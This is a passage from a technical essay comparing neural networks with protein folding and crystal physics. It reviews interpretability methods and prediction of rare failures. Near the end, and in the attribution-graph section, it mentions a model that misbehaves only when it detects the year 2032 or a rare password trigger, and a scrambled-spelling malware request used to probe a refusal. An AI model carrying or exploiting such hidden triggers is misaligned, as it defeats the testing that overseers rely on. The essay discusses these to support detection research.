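To turn this into a theory, Bryngelson and Wolynes (1987), in *Spin glasses and the statistical mechanics of protein folding*, replaced the chain's complicated energy function with random energies that have similar statistics. They compared this to the use of random matrices for heavy nuclei. In the simplest version, the random energy model, a compact chain has $e^S$ shapes whose energies are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $D$. The number of shapes with energy near $E$ is then roughly

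$$e^{\,S - E^2/2D^2}.$$

Let $S = 50$ and $D = 10$, with temperature measured in the same units as energy. Bryngelson and colleagues estimate that the number of compact backbone shapes grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each amino acid added, so $S = 50$ corresponds to a chain of about 120 amino acids. The expected number of shapes with energy $E$ falls to about one at $E = -D\sqrt{2S} = -100$, so a random sequence's lowest energy is about −100.

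At temperature $T$, the most probable energy is $-D^2/T$, and the logarithm of the number of shapes near it is $S - D^2/2T^2$. This reaches zero at the glass temperature,

$$T_g = \frac{D}{\sqrt{2S}} = 1.$$

Below $T_g$, the chain is stuck in one of a few low-energy shapes, and different copies of the same chain can be stuck in different ones.

Now add a native state with energy $-E_N$. It becomes stable at the folding temperature $T_f$, where its energy equals the free energy of all the other compact shapes together:

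$$E_N = \frac{D^2}{2T_f} + T_f S.$$

If the native state has an energy of −111.25, then $T_f = 1.6$, because $31.25 + 80 = 111.25$. At that temperature a misfolded chain typically has a much higher energy, −62.5, but the roughly 17 trillion shapes available at that energy offset the difference.

A random sequence's best shape, with an energy of −100, becomes stable only at $T = 1$, when the chain is already freezing into whatever shape it happens to be in. To fold, a chain needs a temperature at which the native state is stable but the chain can still search for it, so the folding temperature $T_f$ must be above the glass temperature $T_g$. Bryngelson and Wolynes proposed that evolution has selected sequences whose native interactions conflict unusually little, which lowers the native energy. They called this the principle of minimal frustration.

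The table shows how large the gap has to be. The last column is the probability that a random sequence has any shape with energy that low, according to the model.

| Native energy | $T_f/T_g$ | Probability for a random sequence |
|---|---|---|
| −105 | 1.37 | 1 in 4,500 |
| −111.25 | 1.60 | 1 in 4 million |
| −120 | 1.86 | 1 in 100 billion |

A native energy only 11% below the random minimum is therefore enough to separate a good folder from almost all random chains. Wolynes, Onuchic and Thirumalai (1995) report an estimated ratio of 1.6 for real proteins, based on measurements of small helical ones.

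Shakhnovich and Gutin (1990) disagreed that foldable sequences must be rare. In *Implications of thermodynamics of protein folding for evolution of primary sequences*, they argued that under certain assumptions, a significant share of all sequences could have one dominant fold. The two positions are partly compatible, since even a random chain has a lowest-energy shape that can dominate at a low enough temperature. Minimal frustration also requires that the chain can reach that shape in a reasonable time.

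### What the theory averages over

This theory averages over the shapes of the chain. The amino acids remain distinct, and their order matters. Averaging works well where there are many shapes. In the example, the number of misfolded shapes near −62.5 would vary between random sequences by only about one part in four million. Near −100 there are only a few shapes, and which ones they are depends on the sequence.

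The theory therefore treats the many misfolded shapes statistically and the native state individually. A rare ability that depends on only a few units in a wide layer poses a similar problem.

The theory treats the energies of different shapes as independent, although two shapes that share most of their contacts must have similar energies. Schafer, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Learning to Fold Proteins Using Energy Landscape Theory*, report that including these correlations changes the characteristic temperatures surprisingly little. Proteins also aren't random, as Garel, Orland and Pitard (1997), in *Protein Folding and Heteropolymers*, acknowledge about models of this kind. But the theory only requires the wrong contacts to behave as if they were random, which is plausible because there was much less selection pressure on each of them.

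### The fraction of native contacts

To follow folding over time, theorists track $Q$, the fraction of native contacts that have formed. As $Q$ rises, the average energy falls and so does the number of available shapes. The landscape therefore looks like a rough funnel. A barrier arises where the loss of shapes outweighs the drop in energy.

For a fast-folding helical protein of 60 amino acids, Wolynes and colleagues matched the funnel to that of a 27-bead lattice chain. They placed a modest barrier, about three times the thermal energy, at about $Q = 0.6$. They compared this with experiments by Alan Fersht's group on the small protein chymotrypsin inhibitor 2, which suggested that its amino acids are 30% to 70% folded at the barrier. That is consistent with a broad collection of half-folded shapes. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because a wide range of barrier positions would fit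 those numbers.

The theory predicts that past the barrier, at about $Q = 0.75$, the chain can get trapped in a few distinct, nearly correct shapes. Because so few shapes remain by then, the traps should depend on the details of the sequence. In cytochrome c, experimenters eliminated such intermediates by changing a single amino acid.

Researchers have also built simulations in which only the contacts found in the native structure are energetically favorable, which removes energetic frustration entirely. According to *The Energy Landscapes of Repeat-Containing Proteins*, these simulations often correctly predict the structures at the barrier and whether intermediates occur. Their success without any competing attractions strongly supports minimal frustration, but they need the native structure as an input.

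### Folding rates and contact order

The fastest simple proteins fold about a million times faster than the slowest, as Plaxco, Simons and colleagues (2000), in *Topology, Stability, Sequence, and Length*, point out. A theory of folding should explain why. The best-known answer came from Plaxco, Simons and Baker (1998), in *Contact Order, Transition State Placement and the Refolding Rates of Single Domain Proteins*. For a protein of length $L$ with $N$ native contacts, they defined the relative contact order as

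$$\mathrm{CO} = \frac{1}{L\,N}\sum_{\text{contacts}} S_{ij},$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the distance along the chain between the two amino acids in contact. In 12 small proteins, those with a lower contact order folded faster, and the correlation with the logarithm of the rate had a strength of 0.81. For example, a protein with a contact order of 9.4% folded in about 0.3 milliseconds, while one with 21.2% took about four seconds.

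A simple model they discuss suggests a reason. Suppose a contact can form only when every amino acid between its two ends is in its native position, and 60% of the amino acids are. A contact that spans 5 amino acids then forms about 8% of the time, and one that spans 15 forms about 0.05% of the time. A chain with long-range contacts therefore loses more of its freedom before the contacts start to lower its energy, so its folding barrier is higher.

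Energy landscape theory did not predict the relationship between contact order and folding rate. Theorists had disagreed about whether short-range contacts would speed folding up or slow it down. Several had also expected more stable proteins to fold faster, but the correlation in these 12 proteins was only 0.13. *Why do protein folding rates correlate with metrics of native topology* calls the discovery of the contact-order relationship "serendipitous". The theory can accommodate the result, because the shape of the native state should matter most when frustration is low.

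Later work supported the relationship between contact order and folding rate. Paci, Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues (2005), in *Transition State Contact Orders Correlate with Protein Folding Rates*, used experimental data to reconstruct the transition-state structures of ten proteins. The contact order of these structures correlated with folding rate about as strongly as the contact order of the folded structures did.

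Contact order is much less reliable for comparing the folding rates of particular proteins. *Biophysical characterization of the CXC chemokine receptor 2 ligands* measured three related proteins with contact orders between 0.103 and 0.112. Their folding rates differed more than expected, and the one with the highest contact order folded fastest, contrary to the general trend.

Predictors fitted to larger data sets have similar trouble. *Improving the Reliability of Protein Folding Rate Predictions* (Kraljević, Batista and colleagues, 2026) tested four that are available as web servers. On proteins outside their training data, they did about as well as a formula that uses only chain length. In one comparison on 30 proteins, the length formula had a typical error of 2.9 in the natural logarithm of the rate, or a factor of about 18, while one server's error was 7.8. Length hardly mattered among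 Plaxco and colleagues' 12 proteins, so the best predictor also depends on the set of proteins.

### Predicting the structure itself

The theory explains why a sequence can fold but doesn't determine which structure it folds into. In *The Levinthal paradox*, Karplus (1997) separated these two problems and noted that general models can't provide the energy surface of a particular protein. He expected structure prediction to come mainly from analyzing known structures.

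Energy landscape theory did offer a way to learn from known structures. Suppose the energy is a weighted sum of terms, such as one for each type of contact, with weights $\gamma$. Let $A$ list how much each term differs on average between misfolded and native shapes, and let $B$ be the covariance matrix of the terms among misfolded shapes. The gap is then $A\cdot\gamma$ and the roughness is $\sqrt{\gamma^\top B\gamma}$. Their ratio is largest when

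$$\gamma \propto B^{-1}A.$$

Choosing the weights this way makes $T_f/T_g$ as large as possible for the proteins in the training set. A family of models built on this principle can predict some structures from sequence alone, but Schafer and colleagues acknowledged in their 2013 review of these models that perfect prediction was not yet possible. *Transferable Coarse-Grained Potential for De Novo Protein Folding and Design* also notes that leftover frustration in realistic models often prevented them from finding the native structure.

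AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, largely solved this problem for single proteins. Jumper and colleagues describe it in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). They trained it on experimentally determined structures. AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms, because positions that mutate together are often in contact in the folded protein. It then repeatedly refines an estimate of how every pair of amino acids is related and converts the result into atomic coordinates. In a blind test in 2020, its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

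AlphaFold didn't replace the theory, because it doesn't simulate folding. The theory helps explain why related sequences are so informative about a protein's structure. Schafer and colleagues attribute the robustness of protein structures to funnel-shaped energy landscapes, in which most mutations leave the lowest-energy state unchanged. Evolution can therefore produce many sequences with the same structure, and AlphaFold learns from the differences between them.

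Recent work combines the two approaches. In 2026, *Prolines in linkers of multi-domain proteins* calculated contact orders from AlphaFold's predicted structures, so the old measure no longer requires an experimental structure. Other researchers use learned models to predict the whole range of shapes a protein takes. *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (Lewis and colleagues, 2025) trained one such model, BioEmu, on predicted structures, molecular simulations and measured stabilities. BioEmu generates folded and partly unfolded shapes in roughly their equilibrium proportions, but it doesn't predict how fast a protein moves between them.

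### How far networks resemble proteins

Evolution selects protein sequences over many generations, and each new copy of the chain then folds on its own. Training a network could correspond to either process. If it corresponds to folding, the weights are like the chain's shape, and the data and architecture are like its sequence. But nothing has selected the loss landscape to have one dominant solution, except that researchers keep using architectures that train well. If training corresponds to evolution, the weights are like the sequence. But a protein that folds unreliably is often useless to the organism, whereas gradient descent can keep any internal arrangement that gives low loss.

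A protein also has essentially one native state, while a network has many good solutions. Some differ only in how their units are numbered, but others compute the answer differently, as when networks trained on modular addition use different frequencies. A frustrated chain likewise has many dissimilar low-energy shapes, but that is because no shape satisfies all its interactions. Each of the modular addition networks solves its task completely, so finding many different solutions isn't evidence that a loss landscape is frustrated.

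The third difference is that researchers usually know a protein's native state, so they can calculate $Q$ at any stage of folding. The closest equivalent for a network is the progress measure for modular addition, which is defined by one run's final frequencies and works only for that run. If two runs each pick 5 of the 56 frequencies at random, they will have none in common about 61% of the time, and one run's frequencies then couldn't be used to measure the other's progress. For most tasks, researchers don't even have a list of possible features.

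Because of these differences, we can't assume that a trained network has a funnel, or apply $T_f/T_g$ to it. The method of treating the disordered majority statistically while tracking the organized part with a separate variable does carry over, although whether learned features could serve as such variables in large networks is still an open question. The comparison with a random baseline also carries over. A native energy below −100 stands out from a random chain's energies much as an eigenvalue beyond the Marchenko-Pastur edge stands out from a random matrix's spectrum.

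Proteins are further evidence against premise 2, that averages suffice only where the differences between units do not matter. The differences between amino acids matter, but averages over shapes account for the glass temperature and the approximate position of the barrier. Predicting how a particular protein folds usually requires its native structure as well. Statistical theories of specialization have the same limitation, since they need a list of possible roles.

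A learned model eventually filled this gap for proteins, but it was trained on around 100,000 known structures. Researchers have worked out the complete algorithm of only a few small networks. A model that predicted a network's internal structure from its data and architecture would need many more solved examples, and would have to predict a range of possible solutions instead of a single native state.

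## Learned features as the variables of a higher-level theory

Theorists can track protein folding with one number, the fraction of native contacts, because they usually know the native structure. The nearest equivalent for a trained network would be a set of learned features. A theory of features wouldn't have to treat the units as interchangeable, and it could still be much simpler than a list of every weight. It would work only with the right variables, and the theory of crystal vibrations is a standard example of choosing them well.

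### Waves in a crystal

A collective variable is a coarse quantity built from many microscopic ones. Consider a ring of atoms of mass $m$, joined by springs of stiffness $k$. Let $u_j$ be the displacement of atom $j$ from its resting place, and let two dots stand for acceleration. Then

$$m\ddot u_j = k\,(u_{j+1} - 2u_j + u_{j-1}),$$

so nobody can predict one atom without following its neighbors, and their neighbors in turn. Now add up the displacements with weights that follow a wave, $A_q = \sum_j u_j\cos(qj)$, where $q$ fits a whole number of waves around the ring. The sum obeys

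$$m\ddot A_q = -4k\sin^2(q/2)\,A_q.$$

No other variable appears in this equation, so anyone who knows the wave's current size and speed can predict its future without knowing where any atom is. In quantum mechanics the energy of such a wave comes in discrete units called phonons, which physicists use to calculate how crystals carry heat.

A wave in a crystal is a weighted sum over atoms, with positive weights on some and negative weights on others, so unlike a
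 plain average, it depends on which atom is where. A feature that is a direction in activation space is also a weighted sum, taken over units. The springs in a real crystal are not perfectly linear, so its waves slowly exchange energy, and phonons are only approximately independent.

### Removing detail one step at a time

Suppose we replace each pair of neighboring atoms with one atom of mass $2m$, and each pair of springs with one spring of stiffness $k/2$. Long waves travel at the same speed as before, because $2a\sqrt{(k/2)/(2m)} = a\sqrt{k/m}$, where $a$ is the original distance between atoms. The frequency changes by about 0.01% for a wave 200 atoms long and by about 1% for a wave 20 atoms long, and the shortest waves disappear.

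Physicists call the repeated use of such steps renormalization. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into coarse-graining, which removes fine detail, and rescaling, which adjusts the remaining quantities so that the coarse predictions stay correct. A quantity is relevant if it grows from step to step, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it stays the same.

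The central limit theorem is a simple case in which the exact shape of the original distribution becomes irrelevant. If we start with many independent units with mean 0 and variance 1, and repeatedly replace each pair with $(X_1+X_2)/\sqrt2$, the variance stays at 1. The difference between the average fourth power and its Gaussian value of 3 halves each time, so after ten steps it is about a thousandth of its original size.

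A component that all the units share is relevant, because its variance doubles at each step relative to that of the independent part. In these terms, a system has disorganized complexity when the interactions between its parts are irrelevant.

### Four tests for a set of variables

Good variables for a network should pass four tests:

1. Researchers can measure them, and different measurements agree.
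2. They predict one another without the discarded detail. Physicists call this closure.
3. The discarded remainder acts like noise.
4. They still work on data that nobody used to find them.

For closure, let $x$ be the full activity of one layer, $F(x)$ the activity of the next, and $g$ the function that extracts the coarse variables. Closure requires a function $G$ such that

$$g(F(x)) \approx G(g(x)).$$

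Two states with the same values of the coarse variables must then have the same values later. This holds for the waves in the crystal but not for the positions of every tenth atom, which are just as easy to measure, because the atoms in between also affect what happens next.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder writes a layer's activity as a sum of a few dictionary directions $d_k$ plus an error:

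$$x = \sum_k h_k(x)\,d_k + e(x).$$

The strengths $h_k$ are easy to compute, and most are zero for any given token. But separately trained autoencoders often find different features, although *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that agreement between seeds keeps rising long after the reconstruction loss has settled.

Interpretable features may also reveal little about what a network has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features even for untrained models. Some features may therefore reflect patterns in the text that a random network preserves.

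The error doesn't look like noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models. A linear function of $x$ predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length, and 15% to 72% of the variation in the error itself. Larger and smaller autoencoders mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

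Some of this predictability is unavoidable, because the error is part of $x$. The result about length is more informative, because the squared length of uniform random noise in 2,000 dimensions would vary by only about 3% from token to token, and that variation would be unrelated to the context.

Engels and colleagues then separated the part of the error that a linear function could not predict. In the middle layers, at a fixed level of sparsity, this part stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, so larger dictionaries may not remove it. A new autoencoder trained on it learned features that were less interpretable. But this part of the error still raised the language model's loss in proportion to the error's size, so a theory still has to account for it.

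Another way to test whether an autoencoder's error is noise is to compare its effect with that of a random change of the same size. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gurnee that autoencoder errors damage a model's predictions more than such random changes do. In two follow-ups, this gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. The result therefore depends on which kind of random change is used.

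### Attribution graphs

A dictionary of features does not explain how one feature leads to another. To study this, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced a transformer's multilayer perceptrons, which sit alongside attention in each layer and process each token separately. The replacement is a sparse network, called a cross-layer transcoder, trained to reproduce the outputs of all the perceptrons. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to every later layer.

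For a given prompt, researchers hold the attention patterns fixed and add the transcoder's errors back in. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. An attribution graph shows these effects as links between tokens, features, errors and possible outputs. Pruning usually removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behavior.

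Running the replacement without the error corrections is a demanding test of closure because any mistake can spread through the later layers. In an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The reconstruction error was 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

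Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features instead of errors. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt. If each step back accounts for a share $c$ of the influence, then $\ell$ steps should account for about $c^\ell$. The table compares this estimate with two example graphs, one from a cross-layer transcoder and one from separate transcoders for each layer:

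| Transcoder | Completeness | Average number of steps | Estimated share traced back | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The step counts come from a different prompt than the scores, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that the cross-layer version traces more of the influence mainly because its paths are shorter, since its individual steps are hardly more complete.

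Ameisen and colleagues also tested closure directly by changing a feature and comparing how the original model and the replacement model responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The responses differed more in later layers, and the replacement model's predictions of effect size became much less accurate than its predictions of direction. Larger dictionaries of features did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size.

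### What the graphs can explain

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital. Replacing the Texas features with California features from another prompt changed the model's answer to "Sacramento".

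The swap is good evidence that the intermediate variable is real, because the answer changed as predicted. The effects on other features are weaker evidence. The intervention guarantees that some direct effects will agree with the graph, and researchers often have to set features to negative values before the output changes.

Addition shows that these variables predict the effects of some interventions but not others. For 36 + 59, one group of features computes the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should make it add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

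Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers from five organizations have since replicated and extended it, according to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues.

One reason for failure is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally", and an induction head copies "Sally" when "Aunt" appears again. The attribution graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't explain why the head attended to it. In such cases the features are not a closed set of variables, because the most important step, selecting where to attend, depends on something outside them.

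The fourth test is also a problem. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. Unusual prompts like this one are often the ones for which safety researchers most need an explanation.

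### Class means in image classifiers

Some image classifiers have a much simpler set of variables. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, which occurs when training continues long after the network has fit its training data. The last hidden layer's responses to training images of the same class converge toward their average. The class averages, measured from their common center, become equally long and equally far apart. With ten classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them is $-1/9$.

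A simplified model shows why. Treat the response $h$ to each training image as freely adjustable, let $W$ be the output weights and $y_c$ the target for class $c$, and add a small penalty $r$ on the size of $h$. Gradient descent on half the squared error gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -W^\top(Wh - y_c) - r\,h.$$

All images in a class have the same target, so it cancels when we subtract the class average. The deviation $\delta$ of one image from that average then obeys

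$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = -(W^\top W + r)\,\delta,$$

so it shrinks to zero. The equation for $W$ depends on the class averages and on the spread within each class. Once the spread is negligible, the averages and $W$ predict their own future, which is closure.

But these variables describe only the training images. If a classifier gets 10% of its test images wrong, those images must produce responses that differ from the average for their class, and we can't identify them from the class averages. The derivation also doesn't use the content of the images, so it would give the same geometry for random labels. Neural collapse therefore describes how a network stores its answers without identifying the features it used to reach them.

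The result also doesn't carry over directly to language models. Equally spaced averages for 50,000 possible next tokens would need 49,999 dimensions, far more than a typical layer has, and the same context can have several correct continuations.

### A count of effective weights

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes a trained network by how much its weights can vary without raising the loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\epsilon$, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

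$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss rises quadratically in each of $D$ directions, $\lambda = D/2$. Directions that don't affect the loss add nothing to $\lambda$, so $2\lambda$ is a kind of count of the weights that do.

With $P$ examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the smallest value of $P\mathcal{L} + \lambda\ln P$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a $\lambda$ that is larger by 10. The learner switches to the complex solution at about 9,100 examples, where $0.01\,P = 10\ln P$. Given the candidate solutions, the theory can therefore predict an abrupt change without tracking individual units. Gradient descent need not switch at the same number of examples.

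Researchers estimate $\lambda$ by letting the weights drift randomly near their trained values and measuring how much the loss rises. Because $\lambda$ describes the network as a whole, it is more like the entropy of a gas than like a phonon, which is one collective vibration. The estimate can show that a network has changed, but not what it has learned. In networks that learn addition modulo 113 from all possible pairs, for example, multiplying every number by 5 turns a network with frequencies 1, 2 and 3 into an equally good one with frequencies 5, 10 and 15, or the reverse. The two networks have the same $\lambda$ but different features.

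### Renormalization as a way to find features

Greenspan and colleagues propose looking for variables at several levels of detail instead of one fixed list of features. They distinguish implicit renormalization, which a network may carry out as it learns and processes data, from explicit renormalization, which researchers apply when they interpret the network. A good explicit method should follow the levels of detail that the network uses.

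Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, have been described as the clearest example of implicit renormalization. At high noise levels only the overall composition is visible, and details such as texture appear as the noise falls, so the noise level provides a natural scale. Language models have several possible scales, such as the length of a passage or the eigenvalues of a kernel, but nobody knows which is the right one.

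The choice matters because merging the wrong variables makes a description more complicated. In the ring of atoms, merging neighbors leaves each block connected to two others. Merging random pairs would typically connect each block to four others, and merging those blocks at random would typically connect each new block to eight. In a neural network, it isn't obvious which features are neighbors.

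The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary works somewhat like a scale. In an example from Greenspan and colleagues, a feature for scientists splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and others in a larger dictionary. But specific features don't always nest inside general ones. Ameisen and colleagues describe cases in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one, so that the general one represents something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". They also examined 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no single feature that was active in all of them. To get usable diagrams, they grouped related features by hand, which amounts to coarse-graining.

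The agenda's main goal is to guarantee that, given the features a researcher keeps, changes confined to the discarded part cannot alter a chosen behavior by more than a stated amount. Low average error doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the features leave out 10% of the variance in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. The remainder is then about 0.32 times as long as a typical activation. If it points in a random direction, its component along the one direction that controls a dangerous behavior is only about 0.005 times the length of a typical activation, but that component is 64 times larger if the remainder points exactly along that direction.

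Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that such a guarantee may hold only in idealized cases. They also warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behavior. A feature that responds only to a rare password might be one. They propose building a toy model with a known correct hierarchy of features, then a general tool for real networks, but they leave both to future work.

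### Is a network more like a crystal or a tiger?

A reader of *Renormalization Redux* asked whether field theory could identify a tiger's tissues, which is a serious objection to this program. Coarse-graining a crystal is easy because its parts are nearly the same everywhere, but a tiger's liver and muscle differ, so an average over both wouldn't describe either one.

In the reply comparing circuits to impurities in a metal, a *Renormalization Redux* coauthor said they don't want to assume homogeneity. Physicists first derive a theory of the regular crystal as the background. Near an impurity, they then treat the closest few impurities individually and average over the distant ones.

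The ring of atoms shows why this works in a crystal. If one atom has half the usual mass, it can vibrate about 15% faster than any wave in the rest of the ring. The vibration shrinks to a third with each atom away from this impurity, so five atoms away it is 0.4% as large. A theory needs to describe only a few atoms individually because the impurity is rare and its surroundings are regular, but a tiger has no such regular background.

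In language models, a modest number of features can account for much of the behavior on one prompt. In one attribution graph for an acronym, 55 nodes gave a completeness score of 0.70, and 236 gave 0.87. But the rest doesn't yet look like the simple background the analogy requires, since autoencoder errors depend on context and affect the loss.

The evidence for a nearly Gaussian background comes from easier tasks. *Renormalization Redux* cites experiments by Berman and colleagues on handwritten digits, in which a renormalized description made better predictions than the infinite-width theory it started from. The post cautions that this result is unlikely to extend far beyond such digits, which simple Gaussian methods can already learn to classify.

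The reply also makes a more testable suggestion, to model the remainder, meaning the difference between a network and its interpretation, as nearly Gaussian noise instead of only measuring its size. Researchers could compare three versions of a language model on new prompts. All three would keep the identified circuits, but one would keep the exact remainder, another would delete it, and the third would replace it with random draws that have the same mean and covariance. If the third version behaved like the first, the remainder would be statistical in the reply's sense. If it did no better than the second, the remainder would contain organized structure that the circuits had missed.

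Ameisen and colleagues' error-corrected replacement model resembles the first version, and their uncorrected model resembles the second. Neither *Renormalization Redux* nor the 2026 agenda reports an experiment with the third.

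## What can be predicted about a particular network

A wide-network theory describes what training tends to produce, while an attribution graph describes one finished model on one prompt. The economist Friedrich Hayek doubted that science could usually offer more than the first, more general kind of description for organized systems. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), he applied Weaver's term "organized complexity" to economies. According to the commentary *Friedrich Hayek’s The Pretence of Knowledge*, he thought economists could make only "pattern predictions" because they can never find out all the circumstances that decide an outcome. Similarly, the theory of modular addition predicts that units will respond to waves, but not the frequency of a given unit, which depends on the seed.

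A pattern prediction rules out fewer outcomes than a precise one, so it is harder to refute. *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, the introduction to a reprint of Hayek's 1964 essay, describes a tension between insight into complex systems and a narrow reading of Karl Popper's demand that theories be falsifiable. Refutation is less of a problem for networks than for economies, because researchers can train a network many times but cannot rerun an economy. Jordan trained the same image classifier 60,000 times and counted the results.

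Hayek's reason for predicting only patterns doesn't fit networks well either. As Simon and colleagues point out, researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient. Anyone who has the weights can predict the answer to a prompt by running the network. Repeating the training with the same seed, data and order of arithmetic will produce the same network.

*Lesser Degrees of Explanation* finds a second problem in Hayek's method that applies better to networks than the first. A theory may be underspecified, so that even complete data wouldn't yield a full explanation. An infinite-width theory leaves out the random seed, so knowing the seed doesn't improve the theory's predictions.

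We can also have complete data about a network, including every weight, and still be unable to predict what it will do because we can't process the data. There are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so we can't run them all. Reading the weights instead may not help. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. The Alignment Research Center's essay *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that analyzing the finished weights would be hopeless if someone had scrambled them this way, though ordinary training probably doesn't do this.

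### Many networks or one

Premise 4 is that the behavior people want to predict depends on the differences between units. This may or may not be true, depending on whether we want to predict statistics over many networks, the average behavior of one trained network, or its behavior on rare inputs.

A network with one hidden layer shows how the first two differ. Let the inputs be standard Gaussian, the output scale $1/\sqrt n$, and each hidden weight vector of length 1. The output weights $a_i$ are random with mean 0 and variance 1. A rectified linear unit then has an average response of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$, so the network's average output over all inputs is

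$$\mathbb{E}_x[f(x)] \approx \frac{0.40}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i.$$

Over many random networks, this quantity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.40, however wide the networks are. A theory of the whole collection can't predict it more precisely than that. But if you know one network's weights, you can add up its $a_i$ to get the value for that network, without running it on any input. Physicists call an average over the random weights annealed and an average for one fixed set of weights quenched.

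Premise 4 is false for statistics over many networks if it refers to individual differences. The seed determines which unit gets which role, and averaging over seeds removes that information. Differences in kind may still matter, but a theory can describe them with averages, as the mean-field equation does. The main limit here is what the theories can calculate. For example, no theory gives the probability that a language model of a given size will end up in the better of the two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found.

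The average behavior of one trained network is easy to measure. If a classifier gets 5% of inputs wrong, testing it on 10,000 inputs estimates its error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points and requires no knowledge of its units. Premise 4 is therefore false for average error on familiar data. Predicting a network's behavior before it is trained is harder.

### From loss to abilities

Developers can often forecast a large model's loss from smaller models, whether or not a theory explains the scaling exponent. They usually care more about what the model will be able to do, which the loss doesn't determine.

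Suppose two models each assign a probability of 40% to the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Both have the same loss, $-\ln 0.4\approx0.92$. The first model gives each of the three wrong answers 20%, so its most probable answer is correct. The second gives one wrong answer 50% and the other two 5% each, so its most probable answer is incorrect.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They found that each step in converting a model's probabilities into an accuracy score weakened the relationship between performance and scale. To forecast accuracy, one has to predict the probabilities of particular wrong answers as well as that of the right one.

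In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also alter the trend completely. This is strong evidence against assuming that a smooth loss curve implies smooth progress on every task, though a better forecasting method might succeed where a simple trend fails.

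These failures don't establish premise 4 for abilities. The multiple-choice forecasts lack information about the network's outputs, which someone might supply without describing any units. The two clusters of Zhao and colleagues are a different obstacle, because even an exactly correct forecast of the average score would miss both clusters.

### One input in a million

Suppose network A has a loss of 2 on every input, while network B has a loss of 20 on one input in a million, where it does something dangerous, and 1.999982 on the rest. Both have an average loss of 2, so no forecast or measurement of average loss can distinguish them.

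A test on 100,000 random inputs has only a 10% chance of including one on which B fails. It takes about three million inputs to raise that chance to 95%. But if people send B a billion requests a day, it will fail about a thousand times a day.

Training has the same difficulty as testing. Gradient descent can correct only failures that affect the training examples, and the dangerous input may never appear among them. Rare failures can also become common when conditions change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests on ordinary prompts from 2026 would reveal little about how often that model will fail in 2032.

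### Estimating outputs without sampling

Rare failures would be easier to estimate with a method that doesn't require observing them. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) developed such a method for untrained networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network like the ones in most of the theories above. Their method uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs, without running the network.

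The method follows the distribution of activity from layer to layer:

1. Start with the known distribution of the inputs.
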